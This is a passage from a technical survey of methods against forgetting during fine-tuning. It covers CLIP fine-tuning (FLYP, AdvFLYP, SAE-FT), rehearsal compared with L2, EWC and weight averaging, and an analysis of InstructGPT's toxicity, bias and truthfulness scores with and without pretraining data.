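| FLYP with retrieved pairs | 82.6 | 60.2 | 53.6 |
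| FLYP with both | 82.7 | 61.3 | 55.6 |

The extra pairs did not lower accuracy on ImageNet. Rehearsal and new descriptions of the same photos together recovered 7 of the 18 points that FLYP had lost on the other tasks, so most of the forgetting remained. Rehearsal alone recovered 5 points, slightly less than the new descriptions alone. Their gains largely overlapped, since adding rehearsal to the descriptions recovered only 1.3 points more. Better text also helped. The average on the other tasks was 54.0% with descriptions from BLIP2's predecessor and 56.5% with BLIP2's descriptions rewritten by a language model.

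The way Han and colleagues chose the rehearsal pairs may have limited how much the pairs helped. The search looks for captions that resemble ImageNet photos, so it tends to return subjects that ImageNet already covers. Accuracy on aircraft was still only 13.9% with both kinds of pairs, below LP-FT's 15.8%. A random sample of web pairs would cover more of what CLIP could forget, but the ablation compares only the two kinds of anchors, not ways of choosing pairs. The method also needs more computation than FLYP. For each training image, the model must encode a second image and two additional texts, and the developer must generate the descriptions and run the search beforehand.

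### Training against adversarial images

A second line of work uses web pairs to teach CLIP something other than a set of classes. An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels very slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which has the same title as the FLYP paper, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small CLIP model on 14 classification tasks. The model averaged 62.0% accuracy on ordinary images and 2.4% across three kinds of attack, each of which could change a pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range.

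The usual defense is to train the image encoder on attacked images, most often from ImageNet, with cross-entropy on the class labels. This makes the model more robust but damages its zero-shot ability. Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, keeps both the form of the pretraining loss and the kind of data. They took one million image-caption pairs at random from LAION-400M, a public web collection, because CLIP's own data are private. For each batch, the training program first finds small changes $\delta_i$ to all the images that make the contrastive loss as large as it can, and then updates the image encoder to make it small again:

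$$\min_{f}\; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le 1/255}\; L_{\text{con}}\bigl(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\, t_i)\}\bigr).$$

The web pairs are the whole training set here, so AdvFLYP resembles resumed pretraining under attack more than rehearsal mixed into another task. The full version adds two penalties. One compares the model's output probabilities on attacked images with those of the original CLIP and with the model's own probabilities on the clean images. The other makes the same comparisons between embeddings. Averages over the 14 tasks were:

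| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot CLIP) | 62.0 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet labels, cross-entropy | 51.4 | 33.0 |
| The same, with a penalty on output probabilities | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 35.6 |
| AdvFLYP, with both penalties | 55.8 | 38.4 |

AdvFLYP was thus more robust than training on labels and lowered accuracy on ordinary images less, but the drop was still 6 to 8 points. A method that uses no labels or captions, and only keeps the embeddings of attacked and clean images close together, had 59.5% accuracy on ordinary images but only 22.1% under attack. AdvFLYP also did worse on ImageNet itself, as expected, with 52.4% accuracy on ordinary photos against 61.7% for the version trained on ImageNet labels with a penalty.

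Further experiments separate the loss from the data much better than FLYP's ablations do. Xing and colleagues applied FLYP's contrastive loss to attacked ImageNet photos with class-name captions, and then to the same photos with descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can describe images. The scores below are for AutoAttack, the strongest of the three attacks:

| Images | Text | Loss | Penalties | Accuracy under attack |
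|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class labels | Cross-entropy | Both | 33.9 |
| ImageNet | Class names as captions | Contrastive | Output probabilities only | 33.3 |
| ImageNet | Generated descriptions | Contrastive | Both | 36.9 |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive | Both | 37.7 |

Changing only the loss gave no benefit. Replacing class names with descriptions added more than 3 points, and replacing ImageNet with web pairs added less than one. The difference in penalties doesn't explain this, because the second penalty had no effect on the cross-entropy version. Like Han and colleagues' ablation, this suggests that varied text helps more than familiar images. Web pairs did clearly help on some tasks, raising accuracy on car models from 19.3% to 24.6% and on scene types from 29.0% to 34.4%.

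In a small test without attacks, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on either 100,000 web pairs or 100,000 labeled ImageNet photos. The web pairs left average accuracy on the 14 tasks almost unchanged at 62.1%, while the ImageNet photos lowered it to 60.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself stayed at 59.7% with the web pairs and rose to 67.2% with the labeled photos. They did not train on a mix of the two, which would have shown how much forgetting web pairs prevent while a model learns a new task.

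Training the text encoder as well as the image encoder lowered AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.7% to 33.9% and its ordinary accuracy by 2 points, which contradicts FLYP's ablations. Xing and colleagues suspect that training the text encoder distorts it needlessly, since the attacks only affect images. Differences in the tests could also explain the disagreement. Goyal and colleagues classified images with captions that the text encoder had just trained on, whereas the 14 tasks use class names that may never have come up in training.

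### Later methods that beat FLYP

By 2026, several methods had overtaken FLYP on shifted images, and the simplest of them use neither the pretraining loss nor pretraining data. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, went back to cross-entropy on the image encoder and added a penalty

$$\lambda\,\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

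on how far fine-tuning moves each image's embedding from its original position. The images are the new task's own, and the only thing the method takes from pretraining is a frozen copy of the model. Their main method, SAE-FT, refines this penalty. A separate network first breaks embeddings down into thousands of features that people can often interpret, such as "ladder" or "red paint". The penalty then discourages the model from using features for an image that the original model didn't use for it, while leaving it free to change the strength of those it did.

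Others have built on the contrastive loss. CaRot adds a loss that trains the model to match a running average of its own earlier versions. *StarFT* (2025) keeps the model's responses close to the original's on captions that mention misleading details, such as a typical background. CAR-FT, by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, is closer to standard fine-tuning. It uses a KL penalty so that the model goes on recognizing whether an image is, say, a photo or a sketch. Morelli and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet, four of its shifts (all but ObjectNet) and four other datasets of everyday objects:

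| Method | ImageNet | Four shifts | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 86.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 85.0 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 62.5 | 85.2 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 86.5 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 87.3 |
| Cross-entropy with embedding penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | not reported |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 87.8 |

The plain penalty on embeddings beat FLYP by 3.9 points on shifted images and by a small margin on ImageNet. SAE-FT's further gain of 0.1 points is no larger than the variation between its runs, and Morelli and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to control and inspect what fine-tuning changes. These FLYP scores are without model averaging. With averaging, Goyal and colleagues' model scored 63.7% on the same four shifts, still below the penalty's score.

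Standard fine-tuning also scores much higher here than in Goyal and colleagues' paper. Their version scored 55.3% on these four shifts, while the version Morelli and colleagues cite from *StarFT* scored 59.1% with the same ImageNet accuracy. FLYP's scores are close in the two papers, so its lead over standard fine-tuning shrinks from about 5 points to 1.5. On WILDS, its lead falls from 4.1 points to 1.3 on familiar iWildCam cameras and disappears on shifted FMoW images, where FLYP scores 40.1% and standard fine-tuning scores 40.2%. A good part of FLYP's original advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

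The embedding penalty is less suitable for tasks on which CLIP performs poorly before fine-tuning. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP scores only about 10, the penalty did slightly worse than FLYP on both familiar cameras (48.1 against 48.5) and other cameras (34.7 against 36.6). SAE-FT scored 49.6 and 38.1, though the second figure varied by 1.6 between runs. On FMoW, both penalties did better than FLYP, with 42.8% on shifted images.

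Other studies point to weaknesses in FLYP. *StarFT* questions whether contrastive fine-tuning preserves CLIP's ability to match images with captions that don't follow the class templates, and finds that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with FLYP still rely on spurious correlations. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) compares FLYP and L2-SP with its own method, which constrains changes in the model's outputs. It reports that only its own method improved accuracy on shifted images for a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder.

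### Why the contrastive loss might preserve OOD accuracy

No established theory explains FLYP's results. The closest research is on the source of CLIP's robustness, and it suggests that the data matter at least as much as the loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that a contrastive loss alone is not enough. It examined models pretrained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses that compare images only with other images. These models had little or no effective robustness, meaning that their accuracy on shifted images was about what their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

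*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. It trained the same small network on CLIP image embeddings in four ways. The version that learned to match images with captions was more robust than a supervised classifier and two versions with other contrastive losses, all three of which were about equally robust. The two studies' results are consistent if the benefit comes from contrasting images with informative text. That would also explain why FLYP's loss did not improve robustness to attacks when the captions were only class names. But both studies are about learning from captions, and FLYP's captions contain no information beyond the label.

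Mao and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. CLIP's pretraining captions describe a picture's style, background and viewpoint as well as its subject, and they found that fine-tuning corrupts the model's ability to recognize this context. Their penalty, which is meant to preserve that ability, improved accuracy on drawings and renditions, as expected if losing context hurts accuracy. But preserving context can't explain FLYP's gains, because FLYP picks its templates at random, so it may label a photo as a painting, and it works just as well with one template as with 80.

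Drift in the embeddings is the simplest explanation with direct evidence. Morelli and colleagues measured how similar the arrangement of image embeddings was before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. The similarity was 0.40 after standard fine-tuning and 1.00 with the embedding penalty, and accuracy on shifted images was much higher with the penalty. FLYP may cause less drift than standard fine-tuning because pretraining has already made its loss small for similar pairs, so the first updates are smaller. This is a guess, because Morelli and colleagues didn't measure a model fine-tuned with FLYP.

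## Rehearsal compared with weight regularization and model averaging

Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning improved CLIP's accuracy on images from shifted distributions, even when the model was fine-tuned with FLYP. Averaging requires no pretraining data, and neither does the simplest form of weight regularization, which penalizes moving weights away from their pretrained values. If these methods prevented forgetting as well as rehearsal does, developers would have little reason to obtain pretraining data or use computation to train on it.

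### What each method holds fixed

Rehearsal keeps the loss on old data low. Training on the new task can move the weights any distance, as long as the model still predicts the old data well.

Weight regularization restricts the weights themselves. Let $\theta^0$ be the pretrained weights. The uniform version, L2, minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

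so moving any weight by a given distance costs the same. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

where $F_i$ is an estimate of how much weight $i$ matters to the old task. Unimportant weights can move freely.

Model averaging doesn't change the training at all. Once fine-tuning has produced weights $\theta^{\text{ft}}$, the developer computes

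$$\theta^{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^0 + \alpha\,\theta^{\text{ft}}$$

and picks the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that gives the best compromise.

Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* that regularization and averaging generally rely on the assumption that the best weights for the new task are close to the old ones. Rehearsal doesn't rely on this assumption.

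### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the difference. Pretraining has left both at zero, and the losses are

$$L_{\text{pre}} = 5a^2, \qquad L_{\text{task}} = \tfrac12(a+b-1)^2.$$

The pretraining loss depends only on $a$. The task loss is zero wherever $a+b=1$, so a model can do both jobs perfectly at $(0,1)$.

| Method | Final $(a,b)$ | Pretraining loss | Task loss |
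|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0 |
| Rehearsal | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| L2, with $\mu=1$ | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| EWC | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging, with $\alpha=0.5$ | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.31 | 0.125 |

Plain gradient descent changes both weights equally, because the task loss has the same slope in each, and stops when they add up to 1. Rehearsal adds the pretraining loss, which pushes $a$ back to zero while $b$ rises to 1. Any positive coefficient on the pretraining loss leads to the same solution, though a small one takes longer to reach it.

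Rehearsal moves the weights further from their starting point than plain gradient descent does (1 versus 0.71), yet the rehearsed model forgets nothing. A penalty on distance therefore restricts the wrong quantity here. L2 ends at $a=b=1/(2+\mu)$ and averaging at $a=b=\alpha/2$, so both stay on the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and no choice of $\mu$ or $\alpha$ reaches the rehearsal solution at $(0,1)$. Stopping gradient descent early also gives points on this line.

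Even so, a small step back along the diagonal lowers the pretraining loss much more than it raises the task loss. At $\alpha=0.9$, the pretraining loss drops from 1.25 to 1.01, while the task loss rises only from 0 to 0.005, because the task loss is flat near its minimum and the pretraining loss is steep there. This is one reason averaging can recover a lot of lost ability while sacrificing little of the new skill.

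### Where EWC's approximation breaks down

EWC matches rehearsal in this example because its penalty is identical to the pretraining loss. Sanders and Harang (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the method. Near the old weights, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta^0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L_{\text{pre}}}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_i-\theta_i^0) + \frac12\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{pre}}}{\partial\theta_i^2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2 .$$

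The first term is constant, and the second term is zero if pretraining ended at a minimum. The third is the EWC penalty, with the second derivatives as $F_i$. In the example these derivatives are 10 and 0, so with $\lambda=1$ the penalty is exactly $5a^2$.

The expansion leaves out three features of a real network, the first being interactions between weights. Suppose the pretraining loss were $5(a-2b)^2$. Plain gradient descent would again end at $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a pretraining loss of 1.25, while rehearsal would reach $(2/3, 1/3)$, where both losses are zero. EWC would penalize $5a^2+20b^2$, as if each weight acted alone. With $\lambda=1$, the weights would barely move, leaving a task loss of 0.40. Weakening the penalty until the task loss is nearly zero would raise the pretraining loss to 0.80.

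The expansion is also accurate only near the old weights. If the pretraining loss were $5a^2+5b^4$, its curvature in $b$ there would be zero, so EWC would not penalize changes in $b$. EWC would again end at $(0,1)$, where the pretraining loss is now 5. Plain gradient descent would end with a pretraining loss of 1.56, so EWC can be worse than no protection. Rehearsal avoids this error because it measures the pretraining loss again at every step.

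Finally, pretraining usually stops before a language model reaches a minimum, so the slope of the loss isn't exactly zero. The curvature is also difficult to estimate. When Sanders and Harang used second derivatives, about a third of their estimates were negative, so the penalty kept decreasing as those weights moved further away. They had to use the average squared gradient instead, as DeepMind had. It is never negative, but it equals the curvature only under conditions that their network didn't meet. They suspect that these errors grow with the model's size and complexity.

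The example also favors rehearsal because some weights are perfect for both jobs. If the pretraining loss were $5a^2+\tfrac12b^2$, every solution to the new task would reduce old performance. Rehearsal with equal weight on the two losses would end at $(1/21, 10/21)$, with a pretraining loss of 0.125 and a task loss of 0.113. Averaging could reach the same task loss only with a pretraining loss of 0.38, so rehearsal would still offer a better compromise. But if the task loss were $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, the two jobs would require different values of the same weight. Every method would then pick a point on the same curve, and old data would not help. The small models that Marek and colleagues could not teach Spanish without damaging their English were probably close to this case.

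### Averaging after reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known evidence for averaging is in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024). They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data are public. They first trained it on ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and then aligned it with human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Their main alignment method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

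As the reward rose over ten rounds, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell. To test the remedies, the researchers collected the best answers from such a run and retrained the starting model on them with a remedy added.

Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all the tested alternatives that use no old data. These included early stopping, L2, a similar penalty on absolute distance, a penalty on changes in the model's outputs, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The researchers tested each method at several strengths but did not test EWC. In separate runs with PPO, averaging also beat a KL penalty on the reward, the method that had failed to restore reading scores in InstructGPT.

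Rehearsal of OpenLLaMA's real pretraining data did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The common-sense result means little, since the graph spans only about 1.4 percentage points, from 53.8% to 55.2%. Translation scores varied much more, on a scale from about 5 to 30 BLEU, so the evidence for averaging is stronger there.

Lin and colleagues suggest that rehearsal fell short because it covered so little of the pretraining data. They had 400 million tokens of alignment data and added between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text, or 100 million to 1.6 billion tokens. They give the largest amount as about 0.03% of the pretraining data, but 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens is 0.13%. The 0.03% figure is correct for 400 million tokens.

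Although either share sounds tiny, rehearsal data made up 20% to 80% of the training tokens, a large fraction compared with the other studies. The Apple researchers had protected a small model with about 600,000 pretraining tokens, though in a much shorter run, so the number of tokens is probably not the main problem. Text relevant to a rare ability also makes up little of a random sample, however large the sample is. If 0.1% of the pretraining data were relevant to translation, 1.6 billion rehearsal tokens would include 1.6 million relevant ones. That is plenty of text, but on average it would make up less than a thousandth of the data in each training step. Model averaging doesn't depend on how often an ability comes up in a sample.

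The choice of baseline also favored averaging. Lin and colleagues measured losses against the model that had already trained on ShareGPT, and averaging moves the weights back toward that model. Rehearsing web text and books preserves the ability to predict such text, but not necessarily the way the ShareGPT-trained model answered questions. Mixing in ShareGPT conversations, or the starting model's own answers, would have more closely matched what the tests measured. In later experiments by Shi, Kou and Zhou, rehearsing a chat model's own answers protected the model much better than rehearsing text without conversations.

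In the two-weight example, averaging, L2 and early stopping all give the same choices, so something else must explain why averaging did better in a real network. Lin and colleagues propose that the two averaged models rely on partly different features of the input. If each feature sometimes fails, a model that combines both sets makes fewer mistakes, as long as the old and new tasks can use the same features. They expected this to apply most to a network's early layers, which handle basic properties of words, and averaging only those layers did improve both the reward and the old abilities. This experiment supports their explanation better than the proof does, because the proof covers simple classifiers.

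They then gave the early, middle and late layers separate values of $\alpha$, chosen to maximize the likelihood of about 2,000 highly rewarded answers. This improved the trade-off further on OpenLLaMA, and they report similar results on Mistral-7B.

### Learning one task after another

Rehearsal beats weight regularization by a wide margin in the five-task experiments with Llama-2-7b by Huang and colleagues. They compared Self-Synthesized Rehearsal with L2 and EWC for one order of the tasks: answering questions, writing questions, judging sentiment, summarizing and translating. The paper gives the final word-overlap scores and how far each task's score fell after the model had learned it, from which we can calculate the average score just after learning:

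| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks trained together | not applicable | 53.05 |
| No protection | 52.9 | 17.67 |
| L2 | 52.0 | 29.22 |
| EWC | 53.0 | 15.94 |
| Rehearsal of 10% of the real examples | 52.7 | 50.81 |
| Self-Synthesized Rehearsal | 52.8 | 52.61 |

EWC ended with a slightly lower score than no protection, and its penalty seems to have restrained the model very little. The first column shows that the model learned each new task as well with EWC as without any penalty, and it then forgot the task just as thoroughly. L2 reduced new learning by only about a point, so its penalty could also have been stronger. Huang and colleagues don't report the strength of either penalty or how they chose it. The table is therefore only weak evidence of how well regularization can work at its best, though it is good evidence that rehearsal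 works.

They also trained with LoRA, which may work poorly with EWC. LoRA changes the model through the product of two small matrices, so the effect of a weight in one matrix depends on the weights in the other. EWC's penalty leaves out these interactions.

Rehearsal needed very little data here. With 1% of the real examples, or 20 per earlier task, the final score for this task order was 51.16. However, each earlier task was narrow. Twenty examples can keep a model translating into Spanish when asked, but they can't represent everything it learned in pretraining, and this experiment didn't test whether that broader knowledge was retained.

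### Rehearsal and EWC together

Sanders and Harang compared the methods on malware detection at the security company Sophos, a practical problem in which new malware appears all the time. Their model was a five-layer network that classifies files as malicious or harmless, not a language model. They trained it on five months of data and then updated it on each of the next four months in turn, with about 4 million training files per month. They tested the final model on those nine months and on the three that followed. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one. The goal was to match a model trained on all nine months at once.

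L2 reduced forgetting but also reduced learning, and no regularization strength brought the model up to the target. EWC did somewhat better than L2. Rehearsal did much better than either, and rehearsal combined with EWC did best, almost matching the model trained on everything. The study also reports poor results for "model averaging", but these came from averaging the predictions of separate models for each month, so they don't apply to averaging weights.

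Much of rehearsal's lead came from extra training. Sanders and Harang first kept each pass at 4 million files, so a rehearsal fraction of 50% left room for only half of the new month's data. When they added old files without removing new ones, the results were far better, but each pass had 8 million files and took twice as long. They acknowledge that the comparison with L2 and EWC was then no longer fair, because rehearsal used more computation.

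The two-weight example helps explain why the combination succeeded. Rehearsal measures the old loss directly but only on a sample, while EWC approximates it using the whole old dataset, or a larger part of it, so each can correct some of the other's errors. Abbes and colleagues also combined methods for language models, mixing old text into continued pretraining and regularly moving the weights most of the way back toward an earlier checkpoint.

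### A test on models pretrained from scratch

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, applied both rehearsal and EWC to language models of 30 million to 600 million parameters, though their aim was to compare two pretraining optimizers rather than to rank these methods. Models pretrained with Muon, a recent optimizer, had a lower pretraining loss than those pretrained with AdamW, the usual one. With enough pretraining data, however, the AdamW models offered a better trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting. Li and colleagues used rehearsal and EWC to test whether this still held when developers took steps against forgetting.

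They fine-tuned each model on 20 million tokens of instructions, music texts or one of two kinds of mathematics. For rehearsal, they replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of these tokens with general web text of the kind used in pretraining. For EWC, they tried four values of $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 40,000. They combined every setting with a range of learning rates and kept the best trade-offs. This tuning was much more careful than in the other studies.

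Both methods reduced forgetting, and AdamW still came out ahead at large data budgets under both, with one exception for EWC. The paper reports these results for 60-million-parameter models and gives no figures comparing rehearsal with EWC. Its results show that protection against forgetting can change which pretrained model is the better starting point. On instructions and one of the mathematics datasets, AdamW overtook Muon at 80 pretraining tokens per parameter without protection and at 320 with it. A ranking of protective methods on one pretrained model may likewise not hold for another.

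The experiment also weakens a common argument for EWC, that it doesn't need old data. Li and colleagues estimated each weight's importance from 100 batches of pretraining-like text. If these batches were the same size as those in fine-tuning, they contained about 6.6 million tokens, while rehearsal used only 2 to 6 million. EWC can do without old data only if whoever did the pretraining saved the importance estimates along with the weights.

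### Why the rankings differ

These studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Huang and colleagues asked whether a model could still do a few narrow tasks, and even a small sample of old data represents such tasks well. Lin and colleagues wanted to preserve whatever a chat model could do before alignment, and random pretraining text represents those abilities unevenly. Li and colleagues measured loss on general web text, which is what their rehearsal trained the model to predict. That measure would not reflect a method's success at preserving other abilities.

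The strength of a penalty also needs careful choice. In the two-weight example, $\lambda=1$ is the natural choice for EWC, but Li and colleagues used values in the thousands because they didn't rescale their importance estimates. A developer who copies $\lambda$ from another paper could easily get a penalty that has no effect or one that stops the model from learning. The rehearsal fraction means the same thing in every paper that counts it in the same unit, and a poor choice usually does less harm than a poor $\lambda$. Averaging is the easiest to tune because trying another $\alpha$ takes no training. Lin and colleagues could test the whole range of $\alpha$ from a single training run, while each setting of L2 needed its own run.

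None of the four studies compares L2, EWC, weight averaging and rehearsal of pretraining data on the same language model. Lin and colleagues come closest, and their result supports averaging as a way to preserve a chat model's general abilities during alignment with little extra compute. It doesn't show that averaging would beat rehearsal data chosen to match those abilities. For a sequence of narrow tasks whose data are still available, the evidence favors rehearsal.

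### What each method costs

The methods need different resources. The memory figures below assume a model with 7 billion parameters, fully fine-tuned and stored at two bytes per weight:

| Method | Old data | Extra memory during training | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | A sample or a stand-in | None for the model | None if old data replace new data, otherwise a factor of $1/(1-r)$ at rehearsal fraction $r$ |
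| L2 | None | 14 GB for the old weights | Very little |
| EWC | A sample, or saved importance estimates | 28 GB for old weights and importance estimates | A pass over the sample beforehand |
| Averaging | None | None | None, but each $\alpha$ needs testing |

In Lin and colleagues' largest rehearsal run, four fifths of the tokens were rehearsal data, so the model trained on five times as many tokens as it would have with the alignment data alone. Model averaging needed only the two sets of weights they already had.

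Storing rehearsal data costs almost nothing. Bai and colleagues cite a price of about 2 cents per gigabyte. At four bytes per token, the 1.6 billion tokens in that run would take up 6.4 gigabytes and cost about 13 cents to store. Because computation is the main expense, they compared ways of choosing rehearsal examples under a fixed computing budget.

Many selection methods first run the model on candidate examples to see which ones it has forgotten. This scoring takes extra computation, as does the schedule by Thede and colleagues. If a method scores two candidates for every one it keeps, it can rehearse only 60% as many examples as random selection for the same computation. Bai and colleagues tested such methods on small models for classifying sentence pairs, answering questions and translating. When the computation for scoring was counted, the methods did about as well as random rehearsal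 or worse. Methods that chose the examples before fine-tuning began did worst, because they couldn't account for what the new task would damage.

The paper's own method, mix-cd, avoids the extra computation by using predictions that training already produces. It divides the old data into groups, such as languages, and tracks the share of rehearsed examples in each group that the old model got right but the new one gets wrong. If that share were 40% for German and 10% for Spanish, mix-cd would rehearse any given German sentence four times as often as a Spanish one. With the same amount of computation, it gave a better trade-off than random rehearsal on all three tasks.

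The method requires access to all the old data and a record of how well the old model did on each example. A company that trained the earlier stages itself can save that record without extra computation. Anyone else who has the data must first run the old model over all of it, although they can reuse the results each time they fine-tune that model.

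## Whether mixing brings back unwanted pretrained behavior

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the insults, stereotypes and popular myths in web text as well as correct grammar, because the next-token loss rewards both. Developers mix pretraining text into fine-tuning to preserve abilities, but the loss doesn't distinguish those abilities from the behavior they want fine-tuning to remove.

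Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, warned that adding pretraining text to its reinforcement learning "may make certain undesirable behaviors more likely" on some tasks if the text contains those behaviors. They ran no separate experiment on this, but their appendix gives scores for models trained with the pretraining term (PPO-ptx) and without it (PPO), which allow a rough test of the warning.

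### InstructGPT with and without pretraining text

Four of the benchmarks in the appendix concern unwanted behavior. In RealToxicityPrompts, a model continues the beginning of a sentence, and a classifier rates how offensive the continuation is, from 0 to 1. The researchers used 5,000 beginnings spread evenly from harmless to very offensive, so the scores are higher than they would be with the benchmark's usual sampling. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and specially trained models judge whether the answers are true.

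Winogender and CrowS-Pairs measure bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If a model gives the two sentences relative probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, its score for the pair is the entropy

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A model with no preference scores 1. A score of 0.74 corresponds to a preference of about 79% to 21%, and a score of 0.62 to about 85% to 15%. With no special instruction in the prompt, the results were:

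| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 1.3 billion | 0.228 | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| | 6 billion | 0.229 | 0.214 | 0.227 |
| | 175 billion | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Winogender, entropy (higher is better) | 1.3 billion | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.760 |
| | 6 billion | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.719 |
| | 175 billion | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
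| CrowS-Pairs, entropy (higher is better) | 1.3 billion | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
| | 6 billion | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| | 175 billion | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers in percent | 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| | 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| | 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

On toxicity and both bias tests, PPO-ptx's scores are within 0.01 of GPT-3's. The pretraining term restored GPT-3's behavior on plain text almost exactly, which made continuations slightly more offensive than PPO's but improved the bias scores. The better bias scores may mean little, because they use entropy, which measures how strongly a model prefers one sentence over another, not whether it prefers the stereotype. A model that always chose the sentence that goes against the stereotype would get the worst possible score.

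Toxicity is a weak test of whether mixing brings back unwanted pretrained behavior, because plain PPO had barely reduced it. At the largest model size, PPO lowered GPT-3's toxicity score only from 0.231 to 0.228, so there was almost no improvement for the pretraining text to undo.

PPO greatly improved truthfulness, but adding the pretraining term canceled the whole gain in the smallest model, 30% of it in the middle one and 9% in the largest. The smallest PPO-ptx model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored slightly below GPT-3. Human raters also found its TruthfulQA answers slightly worse than those of a GPT-3 model of the same size, while the other PPO and PPO-ptx models did better than GPT-3. The automatic scores may exaggerate the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic metrics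 overstated the PPO models' gains.

The appendix table has no error bars, but the number of test items allows an estimate. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, the 95% margin on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

which is between 4 and 5 percentage points on TruthfulQA. The drops of 24.9 and 11.0 points from PPO to PPO-ptx in the two smaller models are far outside this margin. The largest model's drop of 4.3 points is right at the edge, and the smallest model's shortfall of 1.5 points against GPT-3 is well inside it.

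For the other tests, we can calculate the largest margin of error possible for scores between 0 and 1. On CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,508 pairs, this margin is 0.036, and PPO and PPO-ptx differ by more than that at every model size. On Winogender, which has only 120, it is about 0.12, so the difference is clear in the 6-billion-parameter model, borderline in the largest and uncertain in the smallest. None of the toxicity differences exceeds the largest possible margin of 0.016, though the true margin is probably smaller. All these margins account only for the choice of test items. The table gives one score per model, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs with the same settings.

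The researchers also tested the models with explicit instructions. On the toxicity and bias tests, they told the model to be respectful or to be as biased and offensive as possible. On TruthfulQA, they told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Each cell gives the score for PPO and then for PPO-ptx:

| Test | Instruction | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
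| Toxicity | Be respectful | 0.198, 0.179 | 0.176, 0.204 | 0.205, 0.196 |
| Toxicity | Be offensive | 0.254, 0.263 | 0.382, 0.512 | 0.427, 0.400 |
| Winogender | Be respectful | 0.644, 0.608 | 0.562, 0.585 | 0.527, 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Be respectful | 0.281, 0.310 | 0.258, 0.273 | 0.270, 0.243 |
| TruthfulQA, % true | Answer only if certain | 63.4, 35.5 | 92.8, 73.3 | 87.9, 81.5 |
| TruthfulQA, % true | The same, with six sample answers | 80.7, 32.2 | 76.0, 49.4 | 94.4, 61.0 |

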